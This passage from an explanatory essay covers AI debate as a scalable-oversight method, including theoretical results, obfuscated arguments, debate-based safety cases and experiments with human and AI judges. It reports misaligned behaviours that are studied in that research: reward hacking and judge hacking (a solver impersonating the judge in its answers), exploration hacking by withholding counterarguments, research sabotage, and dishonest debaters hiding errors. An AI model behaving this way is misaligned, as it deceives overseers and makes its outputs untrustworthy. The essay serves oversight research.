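Exchanging reasons is more relevant to the jurors who heard duelling experts. It didn't make the experts more honest, since one always told the truth and the other always lied. The listeners faced a contradiction every time, yet through discernment they did far better than students working alone. They probably managed it because someone who can't solve a maths problem can often still spot the mistake in a bad solution once a rival has pointed to it. Levett and Kovera's jurors also had an expert addressing the other side's methods, but they may not have known enough to tell a serious criticism from a quibble. A judge of two AI debaters could face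 the same difficulty.

Cross-examination could help by forcing an expert to answer criticism, but a lawyer can also use it to suggest that the other side is hiding something when it isn't. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi model a court in which each side questions the other to persuade the judge that its opponent withheld evidence. In their model, the court's decisions get worse without safeguards on the questioning.

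## AI debate as a way to supervise AI systems

Courts let opposing experts argue because jurors can't check the science themselves. AI developers have a similar problem when they train a system to do work they can't fully check. If they reward answers that people rate highly, and the raters miss a subtle flaw, the system learns to write answers that only look right. Methods for dealing with this problem are called *scalable oversight*. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second, equally capable AI system look for the flaws.

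In the debate proposal, two AI systems each answer the same question. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount. The two debaters can be copies of one model, which then improves by playing against itself, as programs have done with the board game Go. To save human time, a second model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts and decide most of the debates. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

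The AI systems in these debates choose their own answers, and may choose the same one, whereas lawyers and campaign chatbots have to defend the side they are given. Proponents hope that a system that keeps losing when it lies will learn to tell the truth.

### Narrowing a large question to one number

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with a debate about how many prime numbers there are in a long list. Suppose the list runs from 1 to 1,024. The right answer is 172, but Alice, one of the debaters, says 173. The judge doesn't have time to test every number, so Alice has to split the list in half and say how many primes each half contains. The judge checks that the two counts add up to 173. Since that total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong too, and Bob, the other debater, points to a half that Alice miscounted. Alice then has to split that half, and so on.

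| Splits so far | Numbers in dispute | Primes, according to Alice | Actual primes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,024 | 173 | 172 |
| 1 | 513 to 1,024 | 76 | 75 |
| 2 | 769 to 1,024 | 38 | 37 |
| 6 | 993 to 1,008 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 1,001 to 1,008 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,001 | 1 | 0 |

After ten splits, Alice has to claim that 1,001 is prime. The judge divides it by 7, gets 143, and declares Bob the winner. Alice could have put her extra prime in a different half, but Bob would have challenged that half instead. If she had given the right count at every step, Bob would have lost whichever halves he challenged. A list of a trillion numbers would take only about 40 splits.

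### What a judge could decide in theory

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, gives an idea of how much debate could help a judge. Suppose the judge can only do calculations whose length grows moderately (*polynomially*) with the length of the question. If a single AI system gives her an answer and a proof, she can check solutions to problems in a class called NP. A sudoku, for example, is much easier to check than to solve. Irving and colleagues showed that with two debaters and enough rounds, she can decide every problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe.

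The proof is short because a debate has the same structure as these problems. The answer to a question q is yes if

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

In words, Alice has a winning strategy. She can open with a statement x₁ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₂), she has a further statement x₃, and so on until the judge H accepts her case. Computer scientists already knew that every PSPACE problem can be written as a game of this kind with a fast referee.

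The theorem assumes that both debaters always find the best possible statement, however much computation that takes, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and base their hopes for real debates on a separate claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Researchers have to test whether that is true for a particular kind of question. One warning sign would be a judge who still changes her mind with every new statement at the end of a debate. Another would be a large gap in ability, since a much stronger debater may tell lies that its opponent can't refute.

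### Why debaters must not cancel out

If two campaigns' messages cancel, voters may end up where they started, with no harm done. Cancellation is a problem in AI debate, though, because the judge's decision is then no better than chance and developers don't learn which answer to reward.

Suppose the winner of a debate gains a point and the loser loses one. If an honest debater beats a dishonest one with probability p, the honest one earns an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points per debate. If p is 60%, the average is 0.2 points, so training favours honesty. At 50%, the average is zero, so training favours neither honesty nor dishonesty. At 40%, the average is −0.2, so training teaches the system to lie.

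A small advantage for the honest side can be enough, because developers can hold many debates on the same question and take the majority verdict. If the honest side wins 60% of the time, the majority of 101 debates is right about 98% of the time. At 50%, the majority is no better than a single debate, and at 45% it is right only about 16% of the time, so repetition makes things worse. These figures assume that the judge's mistakes are independent. If the same trick fools the judge in every debate, holding more debates doesn't help.

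When a judge finds both sides equally convincing, their arguments cancel out, and she may fall back on what she believed before the debate instead of choosing at random. Training then rewards the system for telling her what she already thinks, which is close to the problem that debate was supposed to solve.

### False arguments that nobody can pin down

In the debate about primes, Bob always knew which half was wrong because he could count the primes himself. Real debaters have limited computing power. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that a dishonest debater can exploit this limit with an *obfuscated argument*, a long case that contains a fatal mistake neither side can find.

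Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no known method can practically find its factors. Alice claims that it has no factors. She picks a number X and argues that there are none below X and none above it. Bob knows that one of these claims must be false, but he can't tell which without making progress on finding the factors. If he guesses, Alice splits that range in two and he faces the same problem again. Nearly every small range the judge might check really does contain no factors.

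Alice doesn't need to know where the mistake in her argument is. She can start from any false answer and choose a supporting claim that is about as likely to be true as false. Either the claim is false or it doesn't support her answer, and she doesn't know which. She can then argue in the same way for the claim and for the step from it to her answer, making the mistake harder to find each time. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to reject the RSA argument, since factoring is well known to be hard. They were more worried by obfuscated arguments about physics, which came up when they tested debate with human debaters and seemed impossible to tell from honest ones.

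The judge can't side with whoever says there is a mistake somewhere, because honest debaters sometimes need long arguments too, and a dishonest opponent can make the same claim about those arguments. If a false argument has 1,000 steps and one mistake, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw, which means the two sides cancel out.

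Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for mistakes, or robust enough that it would take many mistakes to make it wrong. Later researchers have tried both approaches.

### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require one debater, Alice, to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. The other debater, Bob, points to one alleged mistake, and the judge looks only at that step. The paper proves that an honest debater can win without doing much more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

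They also proved a version for questions on which people disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one out because she estimates that 75% of people would say it has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, the developers ask a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can raise that rate. This version works best when small changes in people's judgements don't add up to a large change in the final answer.

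This excludes the RSA argument, because Alice would have to write out a check of every possible factor and could never finish. But it also excludes true answers whose full explanation is too long to write. The proof also assumes that both debaters can accurately predict what people would say about each step, and it treats those human judgements as the standard of truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) seeks similar guarantees from a single AI system that has to prove its answer without an opponent.

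### Letting the opponent be unsure

Bob struggles with an obfuscated argument because he has to name the false step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement. Alice, the *prover*, splits her argument into a few claims, and Bob, the *estimator*, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses a claim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She splits that claim in the same way, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim that a person can judge. Alice gains points when she is right about the direction of Bob's errors, and more points when the errors are larger.

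With RSA-2048, Bob can say that each half of Alice's argument has a 50% chance of being true, but that both can't be true. Alice could gain only if she knew which half was false. Neither of them knows, so her ignorance now counts against her.

Under the theorem, an honest prover, Alice, can expect to gain points however powerful Bob is, provided that she can answer every claim in her argument and the argument is *stable*. If Alice is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average score low. This strategy takes only moderately more computation than Alice uses if she splits her argument into few claims at a time, but going from five claims per step to ten raises the paper's limit on Bob's computation about 65,000-fold.

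An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ · ε of changing, where ρ is fairly small. Suppose Alice says that most studies support a drug, because 66 out of 99 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which makes ρ about 4. By contrast, a proof with 100 essential steps has a ρ of 100. Even if each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, the proof could be certain to contain an error.

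So an honest Alice can lose with a correct proof if the proof depends on every step being correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method can't distinguish such a proof from an obfuscated one, and rejecting both is safer than accepting both. They argue that it is reasonable to distrust a delicate argument that rests on imprecise human judgements. A programmer can sometimes avoid the problem by adding evidence, such as by running many tests on the software instead of only arguing that each line is right. But nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

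The guarantee also holds only on average, so a system could still get away with lying on a small share of questions. The July 2026 version of the paper repairs the theorem by correcting an error in how an earlier draft defined stability.

### How many human judgements a debate needs

Even a reliable debate is of little use if it takes too much of the judge's time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little a judge can read and still reach the right verdict. Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and Bob gives the location of a mistake. The judge reads the location, Alice's result for that step and the two values it depends on. For a calculation with m steps, the judge reads at most log₂(m) + 3 *bits*, or yes-or-no pieces of information. A million steps require about 23 bits, and doubling the number of steps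 adds one more. They proved that a number of bits that grows this slowly is enough for every problem that debate can decide efficiently.

This result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the mistake. A bit is also much less than what we normally call a human judgement. Deciding whether a study is flawed may take hours of reading, even if the verdict is just yes or no.

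Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, studied debaters who can't always find the mistake in an argument. In their version of debate, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support her conclusion, one bad paper would overturn it, so she loses. If she says that 66 do, but most of the 99 are actually against her, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of catching a false claim.

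The number of debates needed grows quickly when claims rest on further claims. With five such levels, Bob's chance of tracing the lie through all of them is about 1 in 1,000, so it takes around 3,000 debates to catch Alice with 95% probability. By comparison, checking every claim would mean judging 99⁵ of them, or about 9.5 billion.

This method works for the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate but gives a stronger guarantee, which covers each individual question and makes honesty each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do fundamentally better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for one verdict after another. To handle more delicate arguments, researchers would have to find another way to use what they know about how people judge.

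### What it would take to rely on debate

A theorem about an idealised debate doesn't show that a particular AI system is safe to use. Buhl and colleagues set out what else developers would need to show in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. They imagine an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. The system works for about 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection, then sends back a paper and is reset.

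The argument consists of four claims. First, training has made the system good at debate. Second, a system that is good at debate answers correctly nearly all the time. Third, the system stays that way in use because debate training continues. Fourth, the few remaining errors can't cause a disaster.

That last claim depends on how many bad actions successful sabotage would require. If the system takes 500 actions per session and 1% are bad, it takes about five bad actions per session. This is tolerable if sabotage would require 20, but not if it would require three. The sketch therefore doesn't apply where a single mistake could be catastrophic, and it fails if the system can coordinate its errors across sessions.

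The claim about training requires evidence that the system has been trying to win. A system could deliberately avoid using a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it, and training would then never reinforce its use. Buhl and colleagues call this *exploration hacking* and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. The claim about correct answers requires a form of debate that defeats obfuscated arguments. Their candidate, prover-estimator debate, has a further weakness: Alice could use a word in different senses in different claims, and a judge who sees only the final claim wouldn't notice.

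They conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this kind of research more broadly for using safety cases mainly to justify systems that developers have already built, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use them to manage hazards throughout a system's life.

The safety case also depends on the judges. Random mistakes should average out over many debates, but a shared bias won't, and debaters that train against the same judges could learn to exploit it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) calls this *judge hacking* and cites theoretical work suggesting that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest conditions to meet. Developers can measure judges' mistakes on questions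 with known answers, such as mathematics problems, but the same people may make different mistakes on the questions where debate is most needed.

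## Does hearing two AI debaters help a judge?

Theorems about debate assume the judge is competent, so researchers have to measure that competence. They hold debates on questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't, and count how often the judge picks the right answer. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. The researchers assign this consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, without telling the judge which.

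A consultant is a persuader with no opponent, so these experiments compare people who hear from one AI persuader with people who hear from two on opposite sides. Research on political chatbots lacks this comparison. However, the experiments use questions with right answers, which voters' choices often lack. People wrote the arguments in the earliest experiments, while most later ones used ordinary AI models that researchers simply told to argue.

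### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

Debate did not help judges in the earliest experiments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people had 90 seconds to answer a question about a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words. Quotations from the story made them more accurate, but adding arguments by freelance writers for each answer did not improve their accuracy further. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a rebuttal to each argument. People answered 72% of the questions correctly with the arguments and rebuttals and 75% without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

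Debate did better when the judge couldn't see the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), experienced human debaters read a story and argued over a question about it, using short quotations that the judge knew were genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after these debates and 74% after consultancies with a human consultant. When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies, which was not a detectable difference. This was partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges of its consultancies were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one.

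With a newer model, AI debaters helped too. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that people were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% when they saw only the question. People who can read the stories the questions are about score about 89%, so debate nearly made up for not having read them. AI judges scored 76%, 54% and 48% in the same three conditions.

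Khan and colleagues also made the arguments more persuasive by having the AI write up to 16 versions of each one and keeping the version that another model rated most likely to persuade a judge. AI judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultants were. The added persuasiveness helped consultants most when they were defending a wrong answer, whereas in debates it helped the side with the right answer more. If this held generally, it would be very good news, because AI is becoming more persuasive.

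But the honest side had an unusual advantage in these debates because it could often win by finding the passage that settled the question, and the judge knew that the quotation was real. Someone judging a scientific argument may have all the evidence and still not know what it means. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges without the hidden text. According to Carro and colleagues, debate offered little benefit over asking the judge directly in these tests, and it could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

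### What an opponent adds

Two later studies tested people on real-world facts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less effectively than surgical ones. Half of the participants held mainstream views about the pandemic, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. GPT-4o made the arguments and could cite both reliable and unreliable sources. Participants' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after debates and fell from 61% to 60% after consultancies.

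In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Claude Opus 4.5 did the arguing, and each person saw only one debate or consultancy. Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be due to chance.

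The averages combine people whom the AI corrected with people whom it misled. The published figures from both studies can be separated into the two groups:

| Study and format | Wrong answers that judges corrected | Right answers that judges abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |
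| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |

Two debaters corrected no more mistakes than a lone consultant did. The benefit was that far fewer people gave up a right answer.

A lone consultant often changed judges' minds, whether it was right or wrong. In Rahman and colleagues' study, consultants defending the right answer persuaded 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, and consultants defending the wrong answer persuaded 51% of those who had started out right. Average accuracy barely changed because the judges who were corrected were offset by others who were misled. In a debate, each judge heard both arguments. Judges changed their answer in 26% of debates, compared with 37% of consultancies, but most of the changes in debates were for the better.

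Neither study is conclusive on its own. Rahman and colleagues didn't assign people to the two formats at random. Their debate judges were 51 of the 68 people who had already judged consultancies, chosen partly for their thoughtful engagement. Carro and colleagues' groups were small and started 10 points apart, and the 9-point gap in their final accuracy could easily be due to chance. However, only 4 of 38 people abandoned right answers after debates, compared with 18 of 41 after consultancies. That difference is harder to dismiss, especially because Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern.

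### People who start out confident and wrong

Debate is most needed when a judge already believes something false, but it seems to work less well when the judge is confident in that belief. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges who were wrong but unsure corrected themselves in 62% of debates, compared with 33% for those who were wrong and at least 70% confident. Consultancy corrected 42% of these confident mistakes, though the difference from debate could be due to chance.

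The sceptics started out right on 62% of the specific claims, compared with 64% for mainstream judges, and debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The paper highlights a 15-point advantage for debate over consultancy among mainstream judges, but about half of that comes from consultancy making them *less* accurate. Among sceptics, consultancy also raised accuracy, and debate's advantage of about 5 points wasn't statistically significant.

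Carro and colleagues asked people about each general topic before asking a more specific question. Someone might falsely believe, for example, that nobody has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. Among the 45 people in the debate group who began with a false general belief, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44%. That is a large improvement, but it is still below the 50% expected from random guessing, and it wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

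A lasting correction should also help people with related questions. Carro and colleagues tested this by having 89 other people read a debate on one question and then answer a different one on the same topic. Their accuracy was 58%, compared with 51% on the question they had answered before the debate. The researchers describe this as a benefit that transfers, but the result wasn't statistically distinguishable from guessing.

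Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). Lower scores are better, and someone who always reports 50% confidence gets 0.25. The average score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debates and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancies. So after talking to a consultant, judges would have scored better by reporting 50% confidence every time. Carro and colleagues similarly found that consultancy raised confidence by 16 points on a 100-point scale without improving accuracy, while debate raised confidence by 10 points.

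### AI judges and a fairer form of consultancy

Using AI models as judges would save people's time, but results have been much less consistent than with human judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The stronger models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy.

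In a study by Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o judges that took on the backgrounds and beliefs of individual human participants reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for the participants themselves. The researchers also tested AI judges, but no people, on claims about climate change. A consultant who was right helped these judges and one who was wrong hurt them badly, while debate gave more consistent results.

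Consultancy may be an unfairly weak baseline in these comparisons, because the consultant deliberately argues for a wrong answer half the time, and an AI system answering questions in ordinary use wouldn't do that. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore used *open consultancy*, in which an AI system writes its own answer to a problem and then defends it. In its version of debate, a second AI system, the critic, also says whether it agrees with the answer and why. A weaker AI model then judges whether the answer is correct. The problems were programming tasks and visual logic puzzles, and the judge could see everything the debaters could.

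Even against this stronger comparison, debate helped in three of the five pairings of debaters and judges that Elasky and colleagues tested. It raised judges' scores by 14 to 16 points out of 100, although one gain shrank to 7 when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. The scoring gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. In all three, judges approved fewer wrong answers, so training would reward fewer of them.

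In the other two pairings, debate made no difference. Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a gain. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. For example, if the critic says that a program fails when the input is an empty list, the judge has to work through that case rather than just note that the critic disagrees. In a sample of correct verdicts from one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge had checked the answer for itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic and in only 16–31% with one, so the critic had apparently made it less careful. Neither condition was met in either unsuccessful pairing, so the five pairings can't show whether one condition alone is enough.

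The back-and-forth between debaters added almost nothing. In the three successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether they saw a full debate or only the opening statements. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used trained debaters, points in a similar direction. On hard questions, judges were 57% accurate with one consultant, 62% with two who argued separately for opposite answers, and 66% with debate. More than half of debate's advantage over one consultant came from hearing both sides.

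Rebuttals may matter more on problems that are too long for the judge to read, which these experiments didn't include. In Irving and colleagues' example of counting primes, the debaters need many rounds because the judge can't check the whole list. A programming puzzle, by contrast, is short enough for one good objection to settle it.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that adversarial debate needs a capable judge. It proposes that AI systems instead work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can check.

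### Panels of judges

If individual judges are only moderately reliable, a jury might do better. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting human judges who had read the same debate into groups of three afterwards. The majority's answer was right in 43% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by the judges' confidence gave 46% and 65%.

Most of that improvement comes from the debate, since the groups also voted on their original answers. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 65% of the time, so voting in a small group can add only a few percentage points.

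Discussing a debate did not improve judges' accuracy. Carro and colleagues assigned 127 people to read a debate and then discuss it in small groups for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52% before reading to 63% after, though this rise wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. After the discussion, accuracy was 62%.

Among AI judges, discussion could do harm. Carro and colleagues gave some judges a true belief about the topic and others a false one, then let them discuss the debate. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, those who were outnumbered often gave way, and they did so more often when they were right:

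| Panel of AI judges | Outnumbered judges with a true belief who gave way | Outnumbered judges with a false belief who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 26% | 18% |
| Seven copies of one model | 17% | 9% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 19% | 26% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11% | 28% |

False positions may have been more persuasive in the uniform panels, or the judges may have held on to the false beliefs more firmly because the researchers had told them to hold those beliefs. Mixed panels reversed the pattern, clearly so with seven judges, where discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Requiring three copies of one model to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. The mixed panels had different personas as well as different models, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

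Voting can't correct a mistake that all the members of a panel tend to make. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied 369 people in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* and found that the way a side presented its case could shift verdicts towards it by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right.

### Tired, distrustful or divided judges

These experiments measured judges' accuracy and often their confidence, but little else about how debates affect them, and none reports a direct measure of fatigue. In Parrish and colleagues' first experiment, people became about 4 points more accurate between their first ten questions and their last ten, which doesn't suggest that they were tiring, but each question took only about a minute. Rahman and colleagues' judges spent about 11 minutes on each debate and judged almost nine on average. Anyone who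 plans to employ people as judges would benefit from knowing whether their verdicts got worse towards the end.

Debates may be less tiring to judge than consultancies. Michael and colleagues' judges said that human consultancies felt considerably harder to judge than human debates, because they couldn't tell whether the consultant was lying or hiding something. The debates were also about a third shorter. Even so, in a third of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides. These judges may have stopped out of impatience, or because they lost points for every extra round.

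The only evidence on trust comes from a survey in Parrish and colleagues' first experiment. Of 91 respondents, 21 said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them. They were no less accurate than the others, which makes sense if the arguments weren't helping anyone. Mistrust would be a bigger problem if it led a supervisor to stop reading useful arguments because earlier ones had misled her.

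None of the studies reports whether debate polarized its judges. Rahman and colleagues came closest, because they recruited people from two opposing camps. Mainstream judges were right 71% of the time after debates and 56% after consultancies, while sceptics were right 69% and 64% of the time. Even with similar accuracy after debates, the two groups could still disagree about many claims if each group's mistakes favoured what it already believed.

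## Training AI systems by having them debate

In most of those experiments, the AI debaters didn't learn from the judge's verdicts. Training is a harder test because the persuaders keep adapting to the judge. Suppose 1 in 100 wrong answers contains a trick that always fools the judge. Without training, the trick hardly affects the judge's accuracy. But training makes a model more likely to write whatever earned a reward, so after thousands of rounds nearly all of its answers may contain the trick.

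In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. When another AI model scores the answers, researchers call the method *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*. It works for tasks without an answer key, such as writing a clear report, and is much faster than having people score the answers. However, the model may learn to score well without doing the task well, which is called *reward hacking*. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the tactics that models learn on open-ended tasks.

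In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems with AI judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. One weak judge went from accepting 68% of a model's answers to accepting 100%, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 9%. A stronger judge was more reliable, but it still accepted a solution that gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

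A critic could have pointed out that mistake. But a critic that learns from the same verdicts may find tricks of its own.

### Debaters with assigned sides

In 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small model to debate questions about stories that an AI judge couldn't read. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the same model before this training. When they trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent, the judge didn't become more accurate.

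After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultant seemed to quote fewer and repeated itself more. The debaters that did best with this judge also tended to do best with a different one (a correlation of 0.98), but this was less true of consultants (0.51). Debate training apparently taught the model to present useful evidence, while consultancy training taught it the weaknesses of one judge.

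But the researchers assigned each debater a side, and that side was wrong half the time, so the model wasn't learning to choose correct answers. Developers who use debate for training want the system itself to give better answers.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A solver answered a competition mathematics problem, a critic responded to the solution, and a judge decided whether the final answer was right. The solver and critic were the same model with different instructions, and training in either role changed the same *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

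The judge, a smaller model that didn't change during training, solved about 67% of the problems on its own. The solver started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge, as a new AI system might overtake the older one that supervises it.

The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share, so if six of the eight votes accepted the answer, the solver got 0.75 and the critic got 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison where they rewarded the solver directly for being right. In another comparison, the judge saw the solver's answer without any critique.

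### Measuring the judge's reliability

If most answers are right, a judge can be right most of the time by accepting nearly everything. Kenton and colleagues therefore used the *Matthews correlation coefficient*. It is 1 if every verdict is right, about 0 if the verdicts are no better than guessing and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The formula is

(A · D − B · C) / √((A + B)(A + C)(B + D)(C + D))

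where A is the number of right answers the judge accepts, B the wrong answers it accepts, C the right answers it rejects and D the wrong answers it rejects. Here are three invented judges, each of whom sees 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones:

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts out of 100 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 65 | 5 | 85 | 0.63 |
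| Fooled by the solver | 74 | 22 | 77 | 0.24 |
| Fooled by the critic | 25 | 3 | 47 | 0.21 |

The careful judge's correlation is (65 × 20 − 5 × 10) / √(70 × 75 × 30 × 25), or about 0.63. The judge fooled by the solver gives only eight fewer correct verdicts, but its correlation is much lower because it accepts 22 of the 25 wrong answers. The correlation also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject right answers.

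### What the critic changed

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge became less reliable. The solver's accuracy rose at first, then fell. It had learned to imitate the judge or an opponent in comments inserted into its solutions. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

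With a critic, the solver's reward rose less and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver still skipped steps but didn't learn to impersonate the judge, and its accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. The table shows the highest accuracy on problems that the researchers had kept out of training:

| What determined the solver's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
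| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Right answers | 77.3% |

Using the right answers raised the solver's peak accuracy by 4.67 percentage points over using the judge alone, which is roughly what the solver could have gained from perfect verdicts. Adding the critic raised it by 2.11 points, about 45% of that gain.

That percentage is less certain than it looks. Kenton and colleagues pooled three training runs without a critic and four with one, but had only one run with right answers. If that run had peaked one point higher, the critic would have recovered 37% of the gap. They also counted several answers to the same problem as independent, which makes the comparison look more precise than it is.

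It probably matters more that accuracy didn't fall after its peak. Developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, and a rising reward gives them no reason to stop training. However, accuracy may have held partly because the solver learned more slowly. For debate, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, to a quarter of its usual value, and only about half of each batch trained the solver's role.

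They also tried competition without a critic, by showing the judge two of the solver's answers to the same problem and rewarding the one the judge preferred. This led to reward hacking even faster than judging one answer at a time did. El and Zou's models also competed for approval this way, and most of them became less truthful. In this kind of competition, the judge can compare two answers, but nobody explains what is wrong with either one.

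It's less clear whether the critic has to learn too. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, critics that didn't learn were no better than no critic. But they cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who picked the best of many attempts instead of training, to save compute. In that study, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

The solver's skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than the mathematical skill it learned when rewarded for right answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because a judge has the same weaknesses on many questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. A model could therefore learn a trick on a few problems and use it on many others.

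### Keeping the game balanced

The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the solver has to prepare for any objection. When the researchers didn't limit the critic's output, it learned to write long critiques that convinced the judge, and it won on almost all the problems. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed, in a blog post with the same title as the paper.

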